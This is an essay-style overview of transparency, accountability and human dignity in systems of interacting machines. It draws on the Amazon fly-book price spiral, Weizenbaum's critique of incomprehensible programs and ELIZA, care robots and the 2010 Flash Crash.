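# Transparency and safety in systems of interacting machines, and the argument from human dignity

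## Transparency, interacting machines and human dignity: the basic ideas

Transparency, in the ethics and regulation of computing, is the degree to which a given group of people can find out what a system is doing, why, and on whose behalf. Its opposite is opacity, the condition in which people who need to know why a machine or system acted cannot find out. Most discussion concerns a single machine, such as a program that turns down a loan application from someone who then wants to know the reason. But machines also act on one another's outputs with no person in between, and an engineer who understands every machine involved may still be unable to explain the result. Writers on ethics and law also worry that such arrangements can wrong people even when they injure nobody. They usually express this worry in terms of human dignity, the worth every person has as a person, which others must respect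 and may not trade for anything else.

### Machines that act on each other

An autonomous machine is a program or robot that selects its own actions for some time without a person approving each one. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because it picks its own path around the furniture after its owner presses a button and leaves the house. The definition requires almost no intelligence. A ten-line program that resets a shop's prices overnight meets it, and so does an AI agent, which is an autonomous machine that uses a large language model to plan and to act through software tools.

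A system of interacting machines consists of two or more autonomous machines whose actions depend on each other's outputs, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. For example, an employee and a client might both go on holiday and switch on programs that answer every incoming email. The programs then keep answering each other, and by morning both mailboxes are full of identical replies, though neither person intended to build a system. Many mail programs now prevent this by replying only once to each sender.

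The criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli (2025) draws a tighter boundary in *A Criminology of Machines*, reserving the term "multi-agent system" for AI agents that can, among other things, keep information private, pursue objectives and adapt to shocks. Two automatic repliers would not qualify. Under his definition, agents can interact by sending messages or by changing an environment they share. This part also applies to much simpler machines, which can interact through a public price list, for example.

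### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, wrote in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he thought the price was a joke. When he came back the next day, both copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million, and he began to follow the page closely.

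He soon found the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

and after *n* rounds a starting price *P* has become *P* × 1.2684ⁿ. The price doubles roughly every three rounds. A $100 book passes $23 million after 52 of them, or about seven and a half weeks at one round a day.

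Eisen's published prices fit these two rules closely. Applying the rules in turn to $1,730,045.91 gives $3,536,674 after five steps, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight further rounds give a price within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on April 18. Nothing else seems to have influenced the price.

Each rule made some commercial sense. The owner of profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to price it just below the competition. Bordeebook's rule is odder because it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen's preferred guess is that bordeebook had no copy, expected its much longer record of good ratings to attract a buyer, and planned to then buy the book from profnath, using the markup to cover the cost. If the other seller's price had stayed fixed, either program would have adjusted its own price once and stopped.

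The runaway price is an example of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction between its parts and cannot be identified by examining any one part alone. The growth factor of 1.2684 appears in neither program. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22 percent instead of 0.17 percent, the product of the two factors would have been about 0.99 and the price would have fallen slowly, even with bordeebook's program unchanged. Multiplying the two factors fully explains the runaway price, but neither owner was in a position to do this or had any reason to think of it.

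The price spiral would have been easy to prevent. Eisen remarked that neither program had a "sanity check" on its output, and a check on either one would have stopped both. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's price would have settled at about $254. The owner who set that cap would not have needed to know that the other program existed. So a system can be safe, at least against this kind of failure, even if the people who run it don't know how it works.

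On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on April 23. The old factors do not produce exactly that figure from the new starting point, so one of the sellers may have changed something, but the change evidently did not stop the climb.

### Five things called transparency

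Whether more transparency would have helped the two sellers depends on what the word means. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, distinguishes two nearly opposite uses. Philosophers of technology call a tool transparent when its user sees *through* it, as a practised driver attends to the road and forgets the steering wheel. People who demand transparency from AI want to see *into* the machine. This second use covers several different demands. The paper quotes a passage from the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI that, under the heading of transparency but without defining it, asks for traceability, for explanations suited to the person concerned, and for people to know when they are dealing with an AI system. People also commonly use the word when they demand open code or predictability.

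Open code means that outsiders may read the program. If both sellers had published theirs, a reader could have foreseen the spiral, but only by comparing the two programs, because neither would have looked wrong on its own. Open code reveals even less about machines that learn from data, because, as Andrada and colleagues note, even the designers may be unsure how such a machine arrives at a given output.

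An explanation of one decision gives the reason for a particular output. Bordeebook's program priced a book at $23,698,655.93 by multiplying the rival's listed price by 1.270589. That explanation is true and, for bordeebook's machine, complete, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know why a book costs 23 million dollars.

Predictability is the ability to tell in advance what the machine will do. Eisen could predict the price to about the fifth significant digit, and he and his acquaintances began to think of ways to exploit this. People can predict what a machine will do without understanding it, for example by noticing that the price rose by 27 percent a day. Someone who understands a machine thoroughly may still be unable to predict its next action, because that action depends on input that has not yet arrived. In a system of interacting machines, much of that input comes from other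 machines.

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through each machine and person that contributed to it. Eisen did much of this without access to either program. He was lucky that Amazon displayed both prices, the rules stayed fixed, and hours passed between one program's price change and the other's. Even so, he could trace the prices only as far as the two programs, and he had to guess what the people behind them intended.

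Disclosure that one is dealing with a machine is the most modest of the five. A notice beside the listing that software had set the price would not have explained how, but it would have kept customers from looking for a human intention behind the number, as Eisen did when he first suspected a graduate student with too much free time.

A system can meet any one of these demands and fail the rest, or meet a demand for one group of people but not for another. Andrada and colleagues observe that users and regulators may need different information even when both are judging the same thing, such as whether a system deserves trust. In the Amazon case, each seller could read one of the two rules, while Eisen worked out both without being able to read either.

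### Opacity inside the machines and between them

Each of the two pricing programs was simple, and the difficulty came entirely from how they interacted. When the machines are AI agents, each one is hard to understand on its own as well. Campedelli warns that systems of such agents may become "two-layered black boxes", with one opaque layer within each agent and another that arises from their interactions. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would have to trace the causes, establishing which agent began the harmful behaviour, how it spread and by what path.

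Feedback makes such questions hard to answer. In a chain, where machine A affects B and B affects C, an investigator can work backwards from the outcome. In a loop, each machine's output is the other's next input, so every event is both an effect of what the other machine did and a cause of what it does next. The price of the fly book grew because of the combination of two numbers that different people had chosen. Only Bordeebook's rule raised the price, but profnath's program passed on each rise almost in full, and the spiral would have ended if either program had stopped. An investigator could not identify one seller as the cause from the price records either, because the two prices move together almost perfectly.

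The standard way to test whether one thing causes another is to change it in one case, leave a similar case alone, and compare the results. This works only if the change does not affect the case left alone. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it is normal in a network of machines. An engineer who alters one agent also alters the inputs of every agent connected to it, including those meant to serve as the comparison.

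Unlike fixed pricing rules, language-model agents bring knowledge and tendencies from their training into the interaction and then, as Campedelli describes, adapt to what they read during it, without any change to the underlying model. The rule that an investigator is trying to recover may therefore have shifted during the exchange, partly in response to the other agents. Simpler systems can also cause harm. One of Campedelli's real-world cases is Germany's petrol market, where pricing algorithms came to sustain collusive prices without any instruction to collude. He classes such cases as "unplanned emergent deviance" and thinks they make it difficult to assign blame. Other writers call this difficulty a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

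Campedelli's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much harder a second layer makes an investigation. The two layers need not be equally opaque. A complete record of what passed between the agents would make much of the outer layer transparent by showing who sent what to whom, but it would not explain why any agent responded as it did. A better account of how each agent works internally would not, on its own, reveal a loop between agents.

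### Three versions of human dignity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, English speakers used the word "dignity" mainly for rank until about 1830–1850, and its use for an unearned worth that all people share equally had become normal in politics by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Philosophers and lawyers still disagree about what this worth is. Their disagreement matters for machines because which treatment counts as wrong depends on the account of dignity.

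The most famous account of dignity is in Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), which contrasts dignity with price (his translator Thomas Abbott writes "value"). A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and has dignity if it "admits of no equivalent". Kant ascribes dignity to morality, and to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, because a rational being can act on laws that it gives to itself. He therefore holds that one must treat humanity always as an end and "never as means only". The word "only" allows for cases like a taxi ride, in which the passenger uses the driver as a means but does no wrong, because the driver agrees for reasons of his own. Kant's example of a wrong is a borrower who promises to repay money knowing that he cannot. The lender could not possibly agree to that treatment, if only because he does not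 know about it.

Kant holds that skill and diligence in labour have a market price rather than a dignity, so a machine does not seem to violate a person's dignity merely by taking over their task. But some scholars, including Oliver Sensen, deny that Kant based respect for persons on an inner value. It is also awkward to base dignity on the capacity for rational agency, because a severe head injury could then apparently destroy a worth that all human beings are supposed to have.

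German constitutional lawyers turned Kant's rule into a legal test called the object formula, under which a state violates a person's dignity when it makes them a mere object of a process. *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu, 2014) traces the formula to the jurist Günter Dürig, who wrote in the aftermath of the Second World War and thought dignity was under attack whenever someone reduced a concrete human being to a thing, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The formula identifies violations without defining dignity.

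In an early case about data, the authorities had fined a woman 100 marks for refusing to answer a compulsory sample survey that included questions on her holiday travel. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) declared that the state may not treat a person as a "mere object", and that compulsory cataloguing of someone's entire personality would do so even if the data were anonymous. But it upheld the holiday questions because, in its view, they concerned conduct in the outside world and left the intimate sphere alone. A year later, in a case on telephone tapping, the Court doubted that the "mere object" formula was specific enough to decide particular cases, because people are constantly objects of the law and of social developments and must often obey without regard to their interests. Bratiloveanu reports that the Court now found a violation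 of dignity only if the treatment also put in question the person's standing as a subject or showed arbitrary disregard for dignity.

That qualification is important for automated systems because databases handle people as entries. Under the bare formula, nearly all of them would violate human dignity or, if judges applied it loosely, none would. Opacity may be part of what makes a system violate dignity. In its judgment on the national census, the Federal Constitutional Court (1983) noted that only experts could fully grasp modern data processing, and that citizens might come to fear personality profiles beyond their control. Part of being a subject is being able to object to what a system does with one's data or correct it, and someone who cannot find out what the system does is badly placed to do either.

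Relational dignity is the view that people uphold or deny dignity in how they treat and recognise one another. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf noticed that an insulted man will often reply that he is not a dog but a man like the one insulting him. The philosopher Stephen Darwall builds on this. He holds that making a claim on another person treats that person as someone who can answer for what he does, and that dignity is the standing to make and receive such claims. An obvious objection is that people whom nobody recognises would then have no dignity, although they need it most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply from Jeremy Waldron's work. A man may be legally free and yet in chains, and his legal status is what makes the chains a wrong. In the same way, the word "dignity" can refer both to a status that everyone has and to the demand that others honour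 it.

Relational accounts of dignity put unusual weight on who or what a person is dealing with. A person can argue with a clerk, shame him or ask him to make an exception. If a program turns her down based on another program's output, there may be no one in the process to whom she can make a claim. In 2018, a European ethics group used a relational idea of dignity to argue that people should know whether they are dealing with a machine.

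### Unsafe treatment and undignified treatment

Sceptics doubt that the concept of dignity adds much. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in 2003 that dignity is "a useless concept" and means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. Adam Etinson's work suggests an answer. He observes that many moral wrongs do not strike anyone as violations of human dignity, and a slap in the face need not be one. If the word applies only to some wrongs, it adds something, and the task is to say which wrongs those are.

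Undignified treatment is different from unsafe treatment, which exposes people to a risk of harm, such as injury or the loss of money. Engineers can estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, reduce it, and weigh what remains against the benefits. Treatment is undignified when it denies a person's standing as a person, which it may do without causing any harm. A hospital robot that drops a patient because of a faulty sensor is unsafe, but the fault expresses no attitude towards him. If machines in a nursing home wash, feed and turn a resident on schedule without a single accident, but nobody ever speaks to him or asks what he wants, his treatment is undignified even though the home's safety record may be excellent. A better sensor would not change that. The same distinction applies to the German court's remark about cataloguing a whole personality, since anonymity removes much of the danger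 to the individual but, in the Court's view, not the violation.

The same conduct can violate both safety and dignity. A manufacturer that knows of a lethal fault but leaves the machines running because compensation will cost less than repairs endangers people and also puts a price on them. Some demands likewise serve both purposes. Meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and direct a machine's action well enough to be responsible for it, may prevent accidents and may also ensure that a decision about someone's life remains a human decision. But evidence for one purpose is not evidence for the other. Accident figures can show whether human control makes a machine safer, but not whether the people affected are owed a human decision even when the machine makes fewer mistakes.

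## Weizenbaum in 1976: programs nobody understands and roles machines should not fill

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1976 that some decisions belong to people even if machines would make them well. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he also made a separate argument about large programs that nobody understands but that institutions cannot do without. The book begins with his surprise at how people had reacted to ELIZA, a small program he had written.

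### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

ELIZA, which Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, held typed conversations in English without any model of what the words meant. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried the templates attached to it (Weizenbaum, 1966). One template, (0 YOU 0 ME), matches any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts, and a matching rule puts the third part, "hate", into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have treated "It seems that you photocopy me" the same way. When it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

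The keywords and templates came from a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who mostly encourages the patient to keep talking. Weizenbaum chose this role for a practical reason, because if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient contributes this assumption, and with it much of the sense of being understood.

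Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to stop seeming magical once it was explained. His 1966 article opens with the maxim that to explain is to explain away, and he wanted readers to finish it thinking "I could have written that". According to Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, the programmer Bernie Cosell built his own ELIZA from the published description, without having seen Weizenbaum's unpublished code. The article therefore explained the program well enough for a reader to rebuild it.

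This openness made less difference than Weizenbaum had hoped. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room, according to his account quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024). He was also shocked that some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language and that some therapists suggested automating therapy, according to University of St Andrews lecture notes titled *Joseph Weizenbaum*. A month after the ELIZA article appeared, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues published *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966), in which they hoped that one computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. 99% Invisible reports that the medical community saw a way to give more people access to care, and that the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network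 of therapy terminals in cities.

Weizenbaum concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His secretary's request that he leave the room while she used ELIZA is weak evidence for this. ELIZA's conversations were printed on paper, and she may just have wanted her boss not to read hers. People want privacy for a diary without believing that the diary understands them. The anecdote does suggest that people will confide in a machine even when they know it is a machine, so a notice telling her that ELIZA was one would have told her nothing new.

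### The argument from incomprehensible programs

ELIZA was small enough for its author to explain in a few pages. The ninth chapter of the book is about programs that nobody can explain at all. Much of its argument had already appeared in Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), where the examples include target selection systems used in Vietnam and war games used in the Pentagon. The argument runs roughly as follows:

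1. Teams of programmers assemble large systems over many years, adding whatever makes them work better and following no overall theory. By the time a system comes into use, most of the original programmers have left.
2. As a result, no person or small team understands the system, and nobody can state the rules by which it reaches its results.
3. Nobody can change it much either, because a substantial change to a system that nobody understands is likely to break it.
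4. Institutions come to depend on the system and cannot give it up.
5. A person can answer for a decision, and others can dispute it, only if somebody can find out the grounds for it.
6. Therefore, institutions go on acting on decisions that nobody answers for and nobody can dispute.

Weizenbaum's argument depends on the fifth step, which he does not state but illustrates with a family memory. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the human being who wrote it, and disagree. He thought the systems in the Pentagon had no authors in this sense.

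The dependence in the fourth step results from earlier choices. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum observes that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed that removing it would fatally damage the whole structure. He calls this "virtually a tautology", but a useful one. An institution that cannot now do without its computer may have managed well before installing it.

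Size alone does not make a program incomprehensible. Weizenbaum contrasts the patchworks with two programs that rest on explicit theories, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics. A user who rejects one of Mathlab's answers must either suspect a programming error or disagree with a specific piece of mathematics. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) adds that a system is incomprehensible only in relation to somebody's purposes. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. Rosenberg also doubts that tidier programming would be enough, because it may still be unclear how a well-structured program relates to the problem that people think it is solving.

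Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had raised a different concern in a 1960 article that Weizenbaum quotes at length. Weizenbaum feared that people would never be able to explain some programs, whereas Wiener allowed that they might in principle come to understand every machine they build. But this could take them far longer than the machine needs to finish its task, in which case human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Speed is enough to cause this problem, even if the program is short and has a single careful author. At a thousand rounds a second, the two pricing rules behind the fly book would have completed the whole price climb in about a twentieth of a second, too fast for Eisen to follow.

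The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks accountability is difficult mainly because of how organisations divide up work. Her *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applies to computing the "problem of many hands", a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about government officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can point to the others, and the person who directly caused the harm may not be the one who made the important decision. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators eventually understood a good deal about what had gone wrong, including software errors and a lack of hardware safeguards, but they could not identify a single person to blame. Nissenbaum thought society could restore accountability, for instance through clearer standards of care for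 programmers and stricter liability for producers.

Both difficulties can arise in a system of interacting machines. Neither of the two booksellers could see the combined effect of their programs, and they shared no organisation in which anyone could have assigned responsibility. Weizenbaum's remark about missing authors was an exaggeration about the Pentagon, which did employ programmers, but it is literally true of the Amazon price spiral, because nobody wrote the system that the two programs formed.

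Weizenbaum's conclusion that responsibility "has altogether evaporated" seems too strong. A general who relies on a targeting program he does not understand can answer for choosing to rely on it, much as a driver can answer for taking out a car with untested brakes, although some philosophers argue that machines that kill still leave a responsibility gap. Weizenbaum himself insists in the same article that computer scientists are responsible for what they build, and that anyone who calls such systems inevitable surrenders their humanity. A more defensible version of his conclusion is that somebody may be to blame for adopting the system while nobody can account for a particular decision. Even this weaker conclusion describes a serious problem for a person who wants to contest the decision.

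Bruce Buchanan, one of the scientists behind Dendral, admits in his 1976 review of the book, reposted by akito-fujita (2023), that programs are hard to understand and calls this a great shortcoming. But he argues for building programs that can display their line of reasoning and let users query their assumptions, because this makes them less dangerous in anyone's hands. He thinks a competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them.

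This is a good answer for a single program that works at human speed. Wiener's point limits the value of an override, since a manager cannot overrule a completed action. And, as with the fly book, a true explanation from each program may not explain how the pair behaves.

### The argument about roles

Weizenbaum's other argument would apply even to a program that everyone understood. In a passage quoted by Berry (2024) in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be "correct". He nevertheless thinks that people ought not to give computers such tasks, because the decisions would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Together with what he wrote elsewhere, this suggests the following argument:

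1. Some tasks, including judging a legal case and treating a psychiatric patient, demand wisdom and an understanding of the person concerned.
2. People acquire this understanding by living a human life, which a computer does not do, however intelligent it becomes.
3. A good result does not make up for the lack of it, because the person has a claim to be treated as a whole person.
4. Therefore, people ought not to give these tasks to computers, even to computers that perform them well.

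The second step is clearest in Weizenbaum's *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research. He sees no limit to how intelligent a computer could in principle become. But he thinks its intelligence must remain alien to certain human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a human being.

Weizenbaum is less consistent about whether the prohibition is permanent. In the same passage where he writes "always and necessarily", he adds that people ought not *now* to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody now knows how to make computers wise. If wisdom is the only thing missing, the prohibition will no longer apply once somebody builds a wise machine. It can be permanent only if it also rests on his claim about treating someone as a whole person.

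McCarthy could not see what would be wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. His basic objection was that nobody should lead a patient to regard himself as a "mere object", and he feared that therapy by computer would necessarily do this. The wording is very close to the German object formula, but that formula concerns what the state does to a person, whereas Weizenbaum worried about what the patient comes to think of himself. He offers no evidence for this psychological prediction. The reactions to ELIZA do not obviously support it, because the people who confided in the program were treating a machine like a person. Weizenbaum believed that seeing machines as people goes together with seeing oneself as a machine. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his question of how man came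 to describe machines as human-like "and himself as machine-like". But a patient could easily see the machine as a person without seeing himself as a machine.

Secondary accounts disagree about which jobs Weizenbaum wanted to keep from machines. The central passage names only judicial and psychiatric jobs. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* adds battlefield planning, which certainly troubled him, though largely as an example of a system that nobody understands. A longer, widely circulated list also includes soldiers, police officers, customer service representatives and nursemaids for the elderly. The nursemaid seems to come from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who imagined a "geriatric robot" that bathes its owner and never tires of his stories. Weizenbaum could not have been responding to that robot in 1976, but he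 would have objected to it, because he rejected all projects to substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

He put such projects in the same class as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and believed that the mere thought of them ought to disgust any civilised person. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, finds this part of the case weak and notes Weizenbaum's admission that his judgments have moral force only for himself. Disgust is a poor test here, since Colby evidently felt none at the idea of computer therapy, and he was thinking of hospitals with too few therapists.

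### McCorduck's impartial computer

McCorduck, a historian of AI, replied to Weizenbaum in *Machines Who Think* (1979). Thinking of women and minorities, who have reason to fear human judges, she wrote that she would rather take her chances with an impartial computer. This challenges the claim that no human being should be willing to accept a computer's grounds for a decision. A defendant who expects the judge to hold her race or sex against her may reasonably accept them if she believes the computer would be less unfair, even if she does not believe it is wise.

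Having a human make the decision also does not guarantee respect. Weizenbaum himself complained that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way. On a relational view of dignity, a judge who sees a defendant only as a stereotype denies her standing as a person more directly than a program that has no attitude towards her. A machine may also have an advantage in therapy, where, according to 99% Invisible, early supporters thought people might speak more freely to one.

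But McCorduck's reply assumes that the computer is impartial, which somebody has to check. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, so the two sides disagreed about what impartiality meant. ProPublica's reporters did not have the formula, but compared scores with later criminal records. Outsiders can therefore test a program for bias without understanding it, if they can get the records. This makes McCorduck's reply less vulnerable to the problem of incomprehensible programs than it first appears.

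Even an impartial computer would leave the defendant with nobody to persuade. Courts could instead address part of McCorduck's concern by leaving the decision with a judge and using software to look for prejudice in the judge's record. But a defendant whose judge ignores the results would not be helped, and might still prefer the machine.

### Hibbard on dignity and knowledge

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks that human dignity gives people a reason to build AI, because it requires them to try to overcome their ignorance about the nature of existence and they need AI to do so. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) hopes that humanity will use superintelligent systems to add meaning to life through scientific discovery, rather than pursue a "hedonistic dead end".

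Weizenbaum could accept most of this. He praised Dendral's command of chemistry, and using a machine to help physicists does not make it a judge. Hibbard also means something different by dignity, an ideal that humanity lives up to by seeking knowledge. The dignity of a defendant or a patient is a claim to a certain kind of treatment, so a discovery about the origin of the universe would not compensate someone for a humiliating trial.

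Hibbard's reply to the argument about roles also depends on solving the problem of incomprehensible programs. AI can serve dignity in his sense only if people can understand what it finds, because discoveries they cannot understand would leave them as ignorant as before. Yet Hibbard himself expects future AI systems to learn models of their environment that are too complex for human minds, and he imagines a company whose AI cannot explain to the chief executive what it has discovered about the world.

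### Robots that care for older people

Care for older people is a good test of Weizenbaum's argument about roles, because it calls for respect and understanding but also involves much lifting, washing and fetching. The robotics researcher Amanda Sharkey examined this kind of care in *Robots and human dignity* (2014). Because people use the word "dignity" in contradictory ways, she turned to the capability approach, which holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires real opportunities to do and be certain things. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists bodily health, play, relationships with other people and control over one's environment among them. One can then ask which of these opportunities a given robot would expand or reduce.

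Sharkey found that robots could both help and harm the people they care for. A machine that helps a frail woman to the toilet gives her back some control over her day and may spare her the embarrassment of asking a stranger. A robot that monitors her may let her keep living at home, though she loses some privacy. A robot companion may amuse or comfort her, but she will lose human contact if her relatives visit less often because of it. Sharkey concluded that the approach still needed adapting to the circumstances of old age, and that researchers needed to study the robots' actual effects.

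Her analysis counts against drawing the line around whole occupations. A nurse does many tasks, and a robot may do some of them in a way that leaves the patient better off, even with respect to dignity. The effect also depends on what happens to the time the robot saves, which an engineer could not learn by inspecting the robot. Residents of a nursing home gain if it uses a lifting robot so that staff can spend longer talking with them, but they may go for days without a conversation if the home buys the same robot and dismisses half the staff.

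Weizenbaum's argument is more convincing when applied to the geriatric robot that listens to stories. Help getting to the toilet is useful whoever or whatever provides it, but people tell stories partly so that somebody will hear them, and a robot that worked like ELIZA would only appear to listen. A lonely man might still prefer that to silence, and relatives who leave him in silence have little right to object.

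On the relational view of dignity, the home that dismissed half its staff could wrong its residents even if its robots brought every benefit Sharkey identifies. A home without robots could wrong its residents in the same way.

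## The 2010 Flash Crash: reconstructing what trading programs did to each other

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in about five minutes and recovered most of that loss by three o'clock that afternoon. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, puts the fall at nearly $1 trillion of stock market value. Wiener had worried that machines would finish their work before people could usefully criticise it, and on May 6 trading programs did so. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, took nearly five months to publish a joint report on what had happened, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

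### The sale of 75,000 contracts

Testifying two weeks after the crash as chair of the SEC, Schapiro (2010) said that investors were already worried that day about Greece's finances, among other things, and that the Dow Jones index was down about 1.5 percent by 2 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies. The contract gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves, so a fund that owns shares can protect itself against a fall by selling E-minis. According to the joint report, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

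At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Kyle and Obizhaeva note that the press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or duration. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

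High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any moment, bought many of the first contracts. They had accumulated about 3,300 when they began to sell, and they sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 while the fund's program was still selling. The E-mini lost about 3 percent in those minutes. Other firms, which profit from gaps between futures and share prices, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

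By then few buyers intended to keep what they bought. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The joint report compared this to a game of hot potato.

### How trading volume sped up the sale

The hot-potato trading affected the fund's program because the program set its pace by volume. At 9 percent of volume, it had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to the 27,000 traded in those 14 seconds alone, although the fast traders had bought only 200, net, from everyone else.

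A simplified calculation gives the point at which such a loop runs away. Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts every minute and that the program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. Suppose also that each contract it sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale, before somebody keeps it. The volume *V* in minute *t* is then

V(t) = 10,000 + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1).

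If the volume was 10,000 in the minute before the program started, it sells the following number of contracts in each minute:

| Minute | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

Sales level off at 989 a minute in the first case and 1,636 in the second. In the third, they grow until the program has nothing left to sell. This happens whenever 0.09 × *m* is greater than 1, or above about 11 trades per contract. As with the fly book, the critical number combines rules that different people chose, here the fund's 9 percent and the fast traders' habit of reselling. The fund could have broken the loop on its own by setting a minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute.

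The figures in the table are invented, and the real market also had a second loop in which falling prices led others to sell. But the calculation shows why a rule that looks cautious can fail. Selling a fixed share of volume is supposed to keep a large sale from overwhelming buyers. That works only if volume is a good measure of how much people want to buy, which it wasn't on May 6.

### A pause in futures and a collapse in shares

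At 2:45:28 a safeguard in the futures exchange's computers, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop Logic pauses trading when the waiting orders would move the price beyond a set range. It guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

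Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told senators that trading resumed at 1056.75 and that the price rose to 1097 within three minutes. In its response to the joint report, CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving people time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can test whether prices would have recovered without the pause. Still, the timing supports the claim, especially since the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose.

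Many individual shares kept falling. The firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that a person could check whether the data were wrong or the firm was taking too much risk. Each firm had good reason to do this, but when many stopped at once, they took most of the buyers out of the market. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped buyers and sellers together, these private pauses left sellers with almost no one to sell to.

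Some sell orders then reached stub quotes, offers to buy at a penny or so that firms posted only because they had to post a quote. At the other extreme, a trade in the auction house Sotheby's went through at $100,000 a share, the finance professor James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Angel argued that bad market data had made the crash worse. He thought it unrealistic to expect every firm in the network to keep enough spare capacity for a surge of data that comes once a decade, and recommended safeguards for extreme events instead.

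### Why the official account took nearly five months

The two staffs released preliminary findings on May 18 and final ones on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Futures trading was easier to reconstruct than share trading because all E-minis trade on one exchange, and its records showed which account made each trade and in what order. Shares traded on many exchanges and dozens of private venues, each with its own records.

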